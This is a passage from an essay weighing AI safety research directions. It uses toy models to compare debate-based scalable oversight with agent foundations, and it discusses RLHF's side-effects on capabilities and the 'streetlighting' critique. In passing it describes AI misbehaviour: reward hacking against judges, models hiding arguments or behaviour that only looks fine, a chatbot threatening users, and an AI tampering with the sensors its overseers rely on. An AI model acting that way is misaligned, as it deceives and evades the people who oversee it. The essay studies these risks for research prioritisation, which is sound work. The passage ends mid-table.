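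Similar survey ratings therefore imply that agent foundations is much less tractable than scalable oversight in 80,000 Hours' sense, which is progress per doubling of resources. Agent foundations gets similar ratings because the same sum of money is a larger proportional increase in a small field. Multiplying these ratings by neglectedness would count neglectedness twice. However, the raters may not have considered field size, and eight people might struggle to train 25 newcomers within two years.

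### Signs that a problem is ready

Experts may disagree about a problem's prospects while agreeing on what has happened to it recently. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who wrote the series on pragmatic AI safety, suggest using recent events to find problems at the "edge of chaos". By this they mean problems that are neither so confused that nobody can get started nor so orderly that others have already found the easy improvements. They suggest asking questions like these:

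1. Have there been substantial developments in the past year?
2. Has the way people describe the problem changed recently?
3. Is it hard to tell in advance which changes to a method will work?
4. Is there a new and coherent approach that few people have explored?
5. Has anyone come close to making something work without quite succeeding?

Debate does well on all five. Researchers published several trials in 2026, and the study of obfuscated arguments changed what people think a good protocol has to do. It is hard to predict which formats help, since extra rounds of rebuttal added nothing in one study and collaboration helped only the weakest judges in another. Prover-estimator debate is a new approach. It is also a near miss, because its proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one.

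The questions give a less clear result for agent foundations. Hendrycks and Woodside expect areas that have been highly confused for a long time, unlike new approaches, to be too chaotic. The question of what an embedded agent is has been confused in this way. Smaller problems in the field do better. Löbian cooperation, for instance, now covers programs with limited resources but not neural networks, so it is a near miss. The questions are more useful for choosing a problem within a direction than for judging a whole direction.

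The first question is also biased against small fields. If 100 people produce ten notable results in a year and eight people produce one, the larger field looks much more active, even though it produces fewer per person (0.10 compared with 0.125). Dividing by the number of researchers helps correct for size, but not for a bias towards progress that is easy to see.

Hendrycks and Woodside use metrics as an example of how people can bring a problem to the edge of chaos. A good metric makes it easier for researchers to tell whether they are improving, compare methods, and build on the better ones. Sandwiching provided a way to measure progress in scalable oversight. Agent foundations has no equivalent, so a researcher who found a way to measure progress there might do more to make the field tractable than one who proved another theorem.

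They also suggest keeping a list of ideas that don't work yet and returning to it when conditions change. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper on debate, the only experiment with AI debaters had them reveal pixels. Debate became much easier to test once language models could argue in words, though the basic idea hadn't changed.

### Trying the riskiest part first

A more direct way to judge feasibility is to attempt some of the work. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) considers projects with several parts that must all succeed. He used to begin with the easy parts, then reach a hard part that forced him to abandon the whole plan. He recommends starting instead with whichever part could reveal a failure fastest. This isn't always the hardest part, because a long calculation may be hard but almost certain to work.

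Suppose a part takes time t and has a probability p of success, and a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment while the work is going on. If failures occur at a rate λ, the chance of getting to the end without one is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to p gives

λ = ln(1/p) / t

and the parts with the highest λ should come first.

Suppose a researcher wants to prove a theorem about idealised agents and show that it applies to small trained networks. The proof would take six months and has a 50% chance of working. Checking whether the networks satisfy the theorem's assumptions would take two months, and there is a 30% chance that they do. The failure rate is 0.12 a month for the proof and 0.60 for the check, so the check should come first.

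We can estimate how much time this saves by assuming, for simplicity, that the researcher learns each part's result only after finishing that part and drops the project as soon as one part fails.

| Order | Expected time | Chance that both succeed | Months of work per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof, then check | 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 months | 15% | 47 |
| Check, then proof | 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8 months | 15% | 25 |

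A researcher working through a series of such projects would succeed almost twice as often by starting with the check. The problems are equally hard either way, but the researcher wastes less time on projects that were going to fail. T therefore depends partly on how people work.

Small differences in λ don't mean much. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If failures show up only at the end, doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average and doing the hard one first saves 18. If failures can show up along the way, the hard task has a slightly higher λ and should come first. Steinhardt says that in practice he only sorts chances of success into rough groups. The fivefold difference in the theorem example is large enough to show up even with much cruder guesses.

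A high λ is a reason to do one part of a project before another, but not to choose that project over a different one, or scalable oversight over agent foundations.

### What a cheap trial can show

Steinhardt thinks researchers can learn whether a risky part will work before they finish it. They can replace a difficult component with a cheating version and see how well the rest could perform at best. For example, someone planning to train debaters could first show the judge the exact location of each error. If the judge still can't tell right answers from wrong ones, better debaters probably won't help.

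Barnes and Christiano's team took a similar shortcut by using human debaters, and so found the problem of obfuscated arguments without training any models.

In theoretical work, Steinhardt recommends looking for counterexamples, solving simplified cases and running simulations before attempting a proof. He also looks for reasons why a technique must fail. For example, a logician can check in an afternoon whether a proof technique would work equally well under a second set of assumptions for which the result is false. If it would, the technique can't be right.

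In agent foundations, the link to real systems is the hardest part to test early. A researcher may not know which assumptions to check until a theorem is finished. They could guess a plausible form of the theorem and test whether a small network satisfies its assumptions, but a negative result might mean only that the guess was wrong.

A failed trial can be weak evidence that a direction is infeasible. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a direction is workable, and that if it is, any one attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. One failed attempt would lower your estimate that the direction is workable only to 49%, and ten independent failures would lower it only to 37%. Finding out why an attempt failed can be much more informative, because the reason may rule out many other attempts.

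Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for more than a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and he also made other changes.

### When a trial year is worth it

Trying a direction can be worthwhile even if it looks worse on average. In the earlier example, a year of scalable oversight was worth 0.082. A year of agent foundations was worth 0.0014 if its T was 0.02% and 0.136 if its T was 2%, which averages to 0.069 if the two values are equally likely. Someone who can't learn more before choosing should choose scalable oversight.

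Now suppose this person has ten years and can spend the first on agent foundations. If that year reveals which value is correct, they can spend the other nine on the better direction, worth 0.109 a year on average. The ten years are then worth

0.069 + 9 × 0.109 = 1.05

compared with 0.82 for ten years of scalable oversight.

A trial year rarely gives such a clear answer. If it identifies the correct value 80% of the time, the total falls to 0.93, which is still better than never trying. The trial stops being worthwhile if it is right less than about 62% of the time, even ignoring what the researcher loses by switching. A year of debate experiments could probably be right often enough, since results arrive within weeks. A year of agent foundations might not, because visible results can take much longer, but the researcher would still learn a good deal about personal fit.

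Some evidence from another science supports exploration. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how structural biology labs divided their resources among projects, used simulations to estimate that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. But those labs could see whether they had worked out a molecule's structure, while a year of agent foundations research may end without any comparable result.

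## How much should side-effects on capabilities count?

In the invented two-world example, X was zero, meaning neither direction sped up AI in general. Few people would accept that assumption for scalable oversight. People disagree about how large X is, and most of their estimates are guesses.

### Two channels

A safety technique can make models more capable, as training on tasks that people can't judge might do. It can also make a risky product fit to sell while leaving the model's abilities roughly unchanged. For example, a company can't do much business with a chatbot that insults its customers. If a safety technique stops the insults, the company earns more and attracts more investment, which pays for larger models. Test scores can reveal the direct effect on capabilities but not the indirect one, which is hard to separate from the effects of everything else the company did to increase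 revenue and investment.

RLHF is the case people argue about most. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends the work he did on it from 2017 to 2020, mostly at OpenAI. He saw RLHF as a necessary first step towards debate and recursive reward modelling, more complicated methods that also train a model against an expensive judge. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on human evaluations was impractical, and so took no interest in its deeper problems. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a plan to start with RLHF and go on to debate. Some of RLHF's side-effects should therefore be counted as side-effects of research on scalable oversight.

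Christiano doesn't think RLHF did much to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous. He accepts that it had an effect through the second channel, by making AI systems more useful. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days.

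### What did RLHF do for ChatGPT?

OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before Christiano's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and he attributed most of that to RLHF.

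Christiano disagreed about the cause. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by having it imitate highly rated outputs, and had used RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. In the comparisons he had seen, the difference between the two was real but modest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because users could talk to it directly, anybody could try it, and the public hadn't noticed how good models had become since GPT-3. He also thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect.

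Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, then provided an inconclusive test of what RLHF contributes. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because Sydney kept repeating itself while text-davinci-002, also trained without RLHF, didn't.

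Another comment in the same thread may explain why the two sides saw such different effects from RLHF. It might do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones. Benchmarks mostly measure the good answers, while a company deciding whether to release a product worries about the bad ones. If so, Christiano's comparisons of model quality could be accurate and still understate the second channel.

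The two came closer to agreeing when they converted dollars into time. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of that size, and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. Habryka estimated 8 to 16, partly because he expected the new money to be aimed more directly at AGI and partly because he saw some chance that the race between Google and Microsoft would matter far more than the money. He had credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his figures RLHF's share was at least four to eight weeks. Nobody measured any of this. A few days and a few weeks are both small compared with the years that a research direction takes, but that doesn't settle whether they are small compared with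 the good that RLHF did.

Another commenter argued that RLHF couldn't have been worthwhile either way. If others would have developed it anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, the work did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that a negative effect has to be weighed against the positive ones. This is fair, but the point about timing applies to the benefit as well as the harm. If RLHF was going to exist anyway, its safety benefit was also only an earlier start on what came next.

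That earlier start was worth less than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate to begin working with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He finds this the most compelling argument that the work had little impact, since researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF. A mistake about feasibility therefore affects how a side-effect should be judged, because people accept the downside early and the benefit arrives late or not at all.

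### Does a method beat the trend?

Hendrycks and Woodside propose a check for the first channel. Many safety scores rise as models become more capable, even without safety work. Researchers can plot a safety score against a measure of general ability for existing models, draw the trend line, and see where a new method falls. If the method only moves models along the line, ordinary capabilities work would have brought the same improvement. Differential progress, which is a gain in safety relative to capabilities, requires lifting models above the line.

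If the safety score normally rises by b points for each point of general ability, then

gain over trend = change in safety score − b × change in general ability

Their example is image classification. The standard measure of general ability there is accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because it predicts performance on many other visual tasks. One safety measure is adversarial robustness, which is how accurately a classifier labels images altered to fool it. Training for robustness tends to lower ImageNet accuracy, so it can't be a disguised way of raising general ability. The invented figures below show how three methods might compare if b is 0.5.

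| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in robustness | Gain over trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger network | +10 | +5 | 0 |
| Training on altered images | −2 | +6 | +7 |
| Better training data | +4 | +5 | +3 |

The larger network and the better data improve robustness by the same amount, but only the data adds robustness that a general advance in capabilities would not have brought anyway. Hendrycks adds that whether safety researchers should work on an area can change. If robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would move into it and safety researchers should leave.

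*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) extended the idea to a large set of safety benchmarks for language models. It combined each model's results on general tests into a single capability score, compared that with the model's safety scores, and found that many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A correlation of 0.9 would mean that general capability accounts for 81% of the variation in a safety score. The models are old now, but a developer can still report progress on such a benchmark after doing nothing except train a more capable model.

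For scalable oversight, the nearest thing to a later measurement is Engels and colleagues' finding that judges mostly did better in debates as they became more able. Better verdicts from a newer judge are therefore not evidence that debate has improved. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same judge and debater for debate and consultancy, so the gains they found came from the protocol. But those gains were in how well a judge can check a model, and we can infer little from them about how training a model by debate affects its own abilities.

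Debate rewards correct answers, so the danger is that it could make a model more accurate but no more honest. Hendrycks separates truthfulness into accuracy (having true beliefs), calibration (being suitably confident in them) and honesty (reporting them as they are). He counts accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals, so a model that improved only in accuracy would have moved along the trend. To test for this, researchers would need to compare how often a debate-trained model and equally accurate models trained without debate report what they know.

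The trend test also misses the second channel. Companies hesitate to deploy models that make confident false statements, so an honesty method can be worth a lot of money without changing any general score. Hendrycks accepts that safety has commercial value but thinks the effect is very small compared with working on capabilities directly. He also thinks worrying about every such effect would rule out too much, because even talking about the dangers of AI draws attention and investment to it.

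The test also doesn't settle which of two methods to prefer. Suppose one method produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, while another that takes the same work produces 1 unit of safety and none of capability. If a unit of capability does c times as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the first method is worth 10 − c and the second is worth 1, so the first is better if c is less than 9.

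### Do small speed-ups grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by Conjecture, an AI company that did alignment research, is much stricter about these side-effects. It argues that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should regard speeding up public progress towards it as obviously bad. It quotes Christiano's post as an example of reasoning that too easily permits such acceleration. It also argues that progress compounds, so a small acceleration now becomes a large one later, and that these accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own as small.

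Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that compounding doesn't have this effect if progress is exponential. Suppose capability is C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ and a discovery multiplies it by 1 + g. Then it reaches any given level earlier by

ln(1 + g) / k

which doesn't depend on when the discovery came. If capability doubles every year, a 1% boost brings AGI forward by about five days, whether it happens twenty years before AGI or two. Conjecture had illustrated its argument with a graph in which the "small" push saved a third to a half of the time remaining, which is more than any side-effect anyone has proposed.

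One commenter thought that Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with capability. Suppose capability C grows at a rate of kC². The time left before capability becomes unlimited is then 1/(kC), and a 1% boost to C shortens that time by about 1%. That is about ten weeks if twenty years remain, and one week if two years remain, so earlier side-effects would shorten timelines more. Nobody in the exchange had evidence for either growth curve.

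Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimated AI for longer and then corrected the mistake abruptly, making progress slower at first and faster later. A reply to Conjecture suggests that speeding up progress by a year now might shorten the total time to dangerous AI by only half a year, because computing power, training and product development also take time. If time close to the danger is twice as valuable as time now, because researchers can study the systems that matter, losing a year now and getting half a year back later would balance out. The writer still thought that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3.

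A little evidence counts against the overhang defence. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in technology, described preliminary, unpublished work in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of later progress. If that holds for AI, progress that researchers speed up now won't slow down later to make up for the lost time.

Both sides agreed that side-effects weren't the main problem. Conjecture was most concerned about people who advance capabilities on purpose and justify it as helpful to alignment. Christiano likewise thought the better argument against safety researchers was about their role in training large language models, which was deliberate. Someone choosing between debate and agent foundations is in a different position, because neither requires building a more powerful model than anyone else has.

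### The size of X

A commenter on Conjecture's post, apparently Christiano, complained that the discussion needed numbers and supplied three.

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter's guess was 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly you define safety.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess was 0.1.
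- C is how bad a month's acceleration of capabilities is, compared with how good a month's progress in safety is. The guess was 10.

In a month, safety researchers make one month's worth of safety progress. If they worked on capabilities, they would provide a share A of the month's capabilities progress, and as it is they provide A × B. Each month of that does C times as much harm as a month of safety research does good, so

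harm as a share of benefit = A × B × C

The share is the same for a single researcher with average side-effects. This table shows it for C = 10 and several values of B.

| | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

If B is 0.1, side-effects are worth thinking about but rarely change a decision. At 1 they begin to matter, and at 10 they dominate the choice of project. The commenter had the impression that many people in AI safety would put B near 1, and near 10 for "good alignment work". The commenter considered this the most important disagreement.

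A value of 10 means that a safety researcher speeds up capabilities ten times as much as they would if they were trying to. That is hard to believe as an average over hundreds of researchers, though it could be true in exceptional cases. A few people with an unusual idea can have more effect than many people doing what everyone else is doing, and Habryka's account of RLHF describes roughly such a case.

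The commenter thought most corrections would make the share smaller. The estimate counts other efforts to prepare for AI besides safety research, but it assumes that only capabilities research brings powerful AI closer. Computing power and experience with products also contribute, and the commenter attributed less than 30% of the total to research, which would cut the share from 10% to under 3%. The commenter's own final figure was about 1%.

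Avoiding side-effects also holds back safety research. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the rest, where returns would diminish and people would duplicate each other's work. The commenter guessed that this would be at least two to four times worse than scaling down work on all topics evenly.

In the two-world example with p(A) = 0.8, scalable oversight was worth 0.082 and agent foundations 0.0136. If agent foundations has no side-effects, the ranking reverses only if the side-effects of scalable oversight cancel more than about 83% of its value. With C at 10, that requires B to be above 0.83 if safety researchers are 10% of the total, or above 8.3 if they are 1%. On the commenter's figures, the ranking holds by a wide margin. With B at 1, it reverses if the share is 10% but not if it is 1%, so the result depends entirely on how many people count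 as AI researchers.

Side-effects matter more when the benefit is in doubt. Suppose scalable oversight's side-effects do 0.0082 of harm, a tenth of its assumed value, and the work turns out to be only a quarter as useful as assumed. It is then worth 0.0205 before side-effects and 0.0123 after them, just below agent foundations. The same harm now cancels 40% of the benefit. According to the commenter, most people who call some safety work harmful are thinking of a case like this, because they don't believe the work makes anyone safer. If so, they should argue that directly, since the work would be a poor choice even without side-effects.

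### Do A and C still hold?

The commenter wrote in February 2023. In September 2025, about 620 people worked in technical AI safety, which would be 1% of 62,000 AI researchers or 10% of 6,200. The total is probably nearer 62,000 if you include everyone who does machine-learning research, and nearer 6,200 if you include only those who work on the most advanced models. So the original range for A still looks reasonable, though headcount becomes a worse guide as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

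A rises if the safety field grows faster than the rest of AI, and the share of harm rises with it. This happens because each researcher in a larger safety field contributes a smaller part of safety progress but speeds up capabilities as much as before.

C has probably risen. The commenter expected this, because C depends on how much useful preparation besides safety research happens in a month, and governments and companies would prepare more as AI became more powerful. Little preparation was happening in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. Christiano used the same argument to defend his work on RLHF. A lost week matters more now. As one small example, a month's delay gives governments another month to act on the priorities in the latest Singapore Consensus.

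How far C has risen depends on what you expect to reduce the risk. For someone who shares MIRI's view that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time, a month of delay is worth far more than ten months of alignment research, and C could be 100. If C were 30, B would need to be above 0.28 or 2.8, depending on A, to reverse the ranking in the example. If C were 100, the thresholds would be 0.08 and 0.83, so the commenter's guess of 0.1 for B would reverse the ranking if A is 10%.

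B is harder to update because it differs between methods within the same direction. A benchmark that measures how well a judge resists a misleading argument gives capabilities researchers little to use. Training by debate gives them a reward they already want, for tasks that can't be checked automatically. For example, Carro and colleagues reduced reward hacking, and a model that stops exploiting its judge is safer and also does more of the work its developer asked for. People who want to keep B low in scalable oversight could concentrate on testing protocols, but the safety argument by Buhl and colleagues depends on developers training with them.

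### When safety work can't be hurried

The estimate treats months of safety progress and months of capabilities progress as exchangeable. Nate Soares argues that this is wrong for much of the safety research that matters, because some of it is serial, meaning that each step depends on the one before and adding people can't shorten the sequence. Capabilities work is more parallel, so a larger field finishes it sooner.

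In his toy model, alignment takes 25 years of serial research and 900 researcher-years of parallel research. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the serial research. A project that shortens this to 24 years leaves too little time, even if it completes all of the parallel research. He thinks that when people defend their research on the grounds that it advances alignment by two units for every unit of capabilities, it usually advances the parallel research but reduces the time left for the serial research.

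Soares's example of parallel work is studying a trained model's behaviour, which a large enough group could divide up so that each person examines a different part. His example of serial work is developing a theory of minds. That may need someone to spend years rebuilding the concepts, and perhaps a new generation of researchers who grew up with an imperfect version of the theory and can see past it. He thinks several fields in mathematics and physics developed this way. Debate and agent foundations fit his categories fairly well, since most debate experiments are parallel and much of agent foundations looks serial.

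Soares denies that C in the estimate is a fixed number. In his toy model, losing the first year does no harm, but losing the second loses everything. Because nobody knows when the serial research will finish or when AGI will arrive, each lost day carries a small part of the expected loss. Suppose the research is equally likely to finish at any time from ten years before AGI to ten years after it. A speed-up of four days, in line with Christiano's guess about his own work, then has a 4 in 7,300 chance, or about 0.05%, of making the research too late. For twelve weeks, the middle of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, the chance is about 1.2%. In the invented example, a researcher-year of agent foundations had a 0.2% chance of success, so the first speed-up does about as much harm as losing a quarter of a researcher-year, and the second about as much as losing six.

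That means the side-effects of scalable oversight partly harm agent foundations. But a loss of six researcher-years is large only for a field of about eight people. The serial argument would outweigh the contribution of a successful oversight method only if the speed-ups were much larger or there were many of them.

The commenter who proposed the estimate disagreed with Soares and thought he had offered no real evidence that alignment research is more serial than capabilities research. Christiano also expects most effective safety work to happen late, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Soares answers that this period will be short, so people can do many researcher-years of work in it but few steps that must follow one another. Whether he is right depends on whether alignment needs such steps. Someone who thinks people are still confused about what an agent is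 has much more reason to believe it does than someone who expects the most from experiments.

### Problems that hold back a release

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, made a related argument about the second channel in 2025. He called a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow deployment until someone has solved it. They may still deploy without noticing that illegible problems remain open. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, while work on illegible problems, including making them legible, doesn't have this drawback.

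Suppose the leaders of a company would wait for a solution with probability q. If they would wait, someone has to solve the problem before release anyway, and solving it early costs c by bringing the release forward. If they wouldn't wait, an early solution prevents harm worth b. The work is then worth

(1 − q) × b − q × c

which is positive when q is below b / (b + c). If b and c are equal, legible work is worthwhile as long as leaders are more likely than not to release the system without a solution. Dai's argument therefore needs leaders who are careful about the problems they understand. A person who thinks that competition will push companies to release systems with known faults should favour the legible work.

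Critics of this kind of reasoning point out that it would count against almost any improvement, because people can respond badly to any good news. This objection is a reason to ask for evidence that the bad response will be large, but it doesn't show that the response won't happen.

Both directions include legible and illegible problems. A chatbot that flatters its users is a legible problem, and better human feedback helps with it. A model that holds back good arguments during debate training is a much less legible problem, although the same researchers work on it. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found were illegible until human debaters ran into them, and afterwards anybody who planned to rely on debate could see the problem. Most of agent foundations concerns illegible problems. Few executives would delay a product because nobody has a theory of how an agent should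 delegate to its successor, so solving that problem wouldn't bring a release forward.

Developers may also respond to a safety fix by taking more risks, as drivers might go faster in a car with better brakes. Suppose risk is proportional to how fast a company moves, and a new method halves the risk at any given speed. If the company keeps its speed, risk falls by half. If it moves 50% faster, risk falls by only a quarter, since 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If it doubles its speed, risk returns to its original level. In the discussion of *Notes on risk compensation*, one participant cautions that a model in which risk compensation is the only effect isn't realistic for any field. The same participant notes that capabilities and safety researchers may value safety differently because they disagree about the facts, not only because they want different things. Such disagreement affects how much developers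 speed up, since a developer who thinks the danger is minor has little reason to move faster when it shrinks.

A different worry is that fixes remove warning signs. RLHF trains away behaviour that looks bad and can leave behind behaviour that only looks fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results. They get more realistic examples of failure that way. He also doubts that visible problems push companies towards deep solutions. He expects companies would have tried many other superficial fixes first if they hadn't had RLHF.

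This is a good answer for researchers, who can choose what to train and examine, but a weaker one for the public and legislators, who see only the finished product. An early chatbot that threatened its users might have alarmed both groups in a way that a laboratory demonstration does not. But alarm doesn't reliably lead to caution, and another commenter on Conjecture's post observed that greater awareness of AI risk has sometimes led people to push capabilities faster.

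### Does agent foundations have side-effects?

The comparison so far has assumed that X is zero for agent foundations, but Soares says that some theoretical research of this kind might advance capabilities. He still feels much more positive about it than about most work with that risk, and he wants more people to do it, as long as they don't publish large advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer.

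He expects unusual research to shorten timelines rarely but by a lot, and mainstream research to do so often but by a little, since someone else would probably have had the same mainstream idea within months. The expected harm can be about the same. A 1 in 200 chance of bringing AGI forward by a year brings it forward by 1.8 days on average, and an even chance of bringing it forward by four days brings it forward by 2. People who look only at what has happened so far will probably notice only the harm from mainstream research.

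There is little evidence that agent foundations has side-effects of the first kind. The closest example is that two of Dewey's contacts took inspiration from AIXI, and inspiration is a real but unpredictable route from theory to capabilities. The second kind hardly arises, because no company sells a product that a theorem about embedded agents has made fit for release. Small side-effects from agent foundations would also barely change the example. If they cancelled a tenth of its value, the side-effects of scalable oversight would have to cancel 85% of that direction's value, instead of 83%, to reverse the ranking.

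The more the field's theorems apply to real systems, the more useful they are for safety, and the more likely they are to help somebody build a better system. So an advocate who expects the theory to transfer can't also assume that B will stay near zero.

Because of this possibility, MIRI announced in 2018 that it would not publish its research by default. It continued to release some agent foundations research, including the frameworks it highlighted in 2020. Such a policy is less useful to scalable oversight researchers, because their methods must reach developers to be used in training, and developers are also the people best placed to use them to advance capabilities.

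Secrecy lowers X, but it also lowers the chance of success, because other researchers can't build on results they haven't seen or find the errors in them. Secrecy also makes feasibility harder to judge. When MIRI reported limited progress on its 2017 programme, outsiders couldn't check this for themselves because they couldn't examine most of the work. The field has so few people that losing even a handful of possible contributors could do more harm than the side-effects that secrecy prevents, unless one of the unpublished results would have brought AGI much closer.

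## Does favouring feasible problems lead researchers to the wrong ones?

Someone who multiplies importance by the chance of success is right to prefer the easier of two equally important problems. But people can rarely estimate either number well, so they tend to judge a problem by whether work on it is producing results. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that this has led most AI safety researchers to the wrong problems. He calls the habit "streetlighting", after the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

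### Who stays in the field

Wentworth's main argument is about selection. In his example, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees, and each gets a few months to try alignment research. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge and Bob chooses debate.

1. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard and correctly sees that she is getting nowhere. Bob has some small but tangible results.
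2. Alice leaves to work on technical governance. (She might also burn out, or her funders might notice that she has produced nothing.) Bob feels he is making progress and his funders can see it, so he stays.
3. Nobody can easily measure how much either person's work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Results are easy to measure, so they decide who stays.
4. The same thing happens to many other newcomers, and most of the field ends up on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

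This can happen without anyone making a mistake. MIRI's leaders took much the same path as Alice when they lost hope in agent foundations and turned to policy.

Even if newcomers split evenly between an easy problem and a hard one, most of the field can end up working on the easy one because people are more likely to stay on it. Suppose 100 people a year start on each problem, and each year 80% of the people on the easy problem stay for another year, compared with 20% on the hard one. The numbers settle at 500 people on the easy problem and 125 on the hard one, so four-fifths of the field works on the easy problem.

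Wentworth thinks newcomers do favour easier problems, and his second argument explains why. Carol, who is also studying latent knowledge, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and that in extreme cases nothing in the data would reveal the problem, so there would be nothing to train against. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors at all. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she goes back to something easier.

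Carol chooses her problem first and justifies the choice afterwards, if at all. She may add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem would be impossible without it. She may say that solving the easier version is still useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder version. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about justifying her choice, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

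If this means that 160 of the 200 newcomers start on the easy problem, the numbers settle at 800 researchers on the easy problem and 50 on the hard one. The hard problem's share falls from 20% to 6%.

Companies also choose among approaches to safety. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build AGI first and also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is very difficult and can't be combined with a race. With some effort, he can interpret another expert's views as permitting a race, so he adopts those. If companies choose this way, a method's popularity inside them is poor evidence that it works.

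Wentworth has less evidence for Carol's story than for Alice's and Bob's. He mentions a workshop where people had to solve puzzle-game levels on the first attempt and apparently kept inventing assumptions that made the levels easier. A commenter doubted that researchers behave this way, since people who point out an important new difficulty usually gain respect for it. Wentworth says that someone who loses one rationalisation will promptly find another, but a researcher with good reasons for choosing the easier problem would also keep defending the choice, so you have to examine the reasons to tell the two apart.

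### Which problems are they missing?

Neither argument shows which problems matter. For that, Wentworth refers readers to his own earlier posts and to Soares's *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022). Soares calls the central difficulty the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI system's abilities to start working far outside the situations it was trained for, while the good behaviour that developers trained into it does not carry over in the same way. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people invented birth control once they became capable enough.

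Soares applies this to a plan for eliciting latent knowledge in which developers train a second system to report what the first one knows. The first system may gain abilities from somewhere other than training, much as people gained most of theirs from culture rather than genes. Developers then couldn't count on further training to correct it quickly. The second system may also stop understanding the first. Soares imagines scientists who have learned to read animals' brains, from early mammals up to apes, and then have to read the thoughts of a human doing topology. Even if the second system keeps up, developers need some way to keep it honest through the same change.

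Soares counted about three research approaches supported by MIRI that were attacking part of the difficulty, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. By his count, at least nine assumed the difficulty away or tried to avoid it. He thought the problem was only normally hard, but expected "death by problem not assailed". He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of the plans, since he had written most of them up as imaginary conversations and hadn't checked most with the people concerned.

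Soares did not claim that theory was feasible. He credited Kosoy and Garrabrant, whose frameworks for embedded agency appeared earlier, with working on the right confusions. But he expected such work, at the pace of the previous decade, to take a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI. He hoped that early breakthroughs might speed it up, or that fifty people might find something that three to six had missed.

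Soares and Wentworth distinguish hard from easy differently. Wentworth uses latent knowledge as his example of a hard problem, while Soares lists a plan for solving it among those that miss the difficulty. These views are compatible, because someone can choose the right problem and still have a plan that avoids its hardest part. But the difference means that their criticism doesn't simply favour agent foundations over scalable oversight. Alice, Bob and Carol all work on problems closely tied to oversight.

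### What the selection argument shows

Bob would have had results after a few months whether or not debate was important, so his results are weak evidence that it is. Likewise, a field's size and number of papers are weak evidence that the field is important. This part of the argument is convincing.

Easy problems may still be important, and Wentworth himself says they could be the right ones to work on. Favouring them hurts the field only if they are less likely to matter than hard ones. For example, a field might have 100 problems, 50 easy and 50 hard, including 20 bottlenecks that someone has to solve. Researchers spend 80% of their effort on the easy problems and the rest on the hard ones, dividing their effort evenly within each group.

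| | Easy problems that are bottlenecks | Hard problems that are bottlenecks | Effort spent on bottlenecks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
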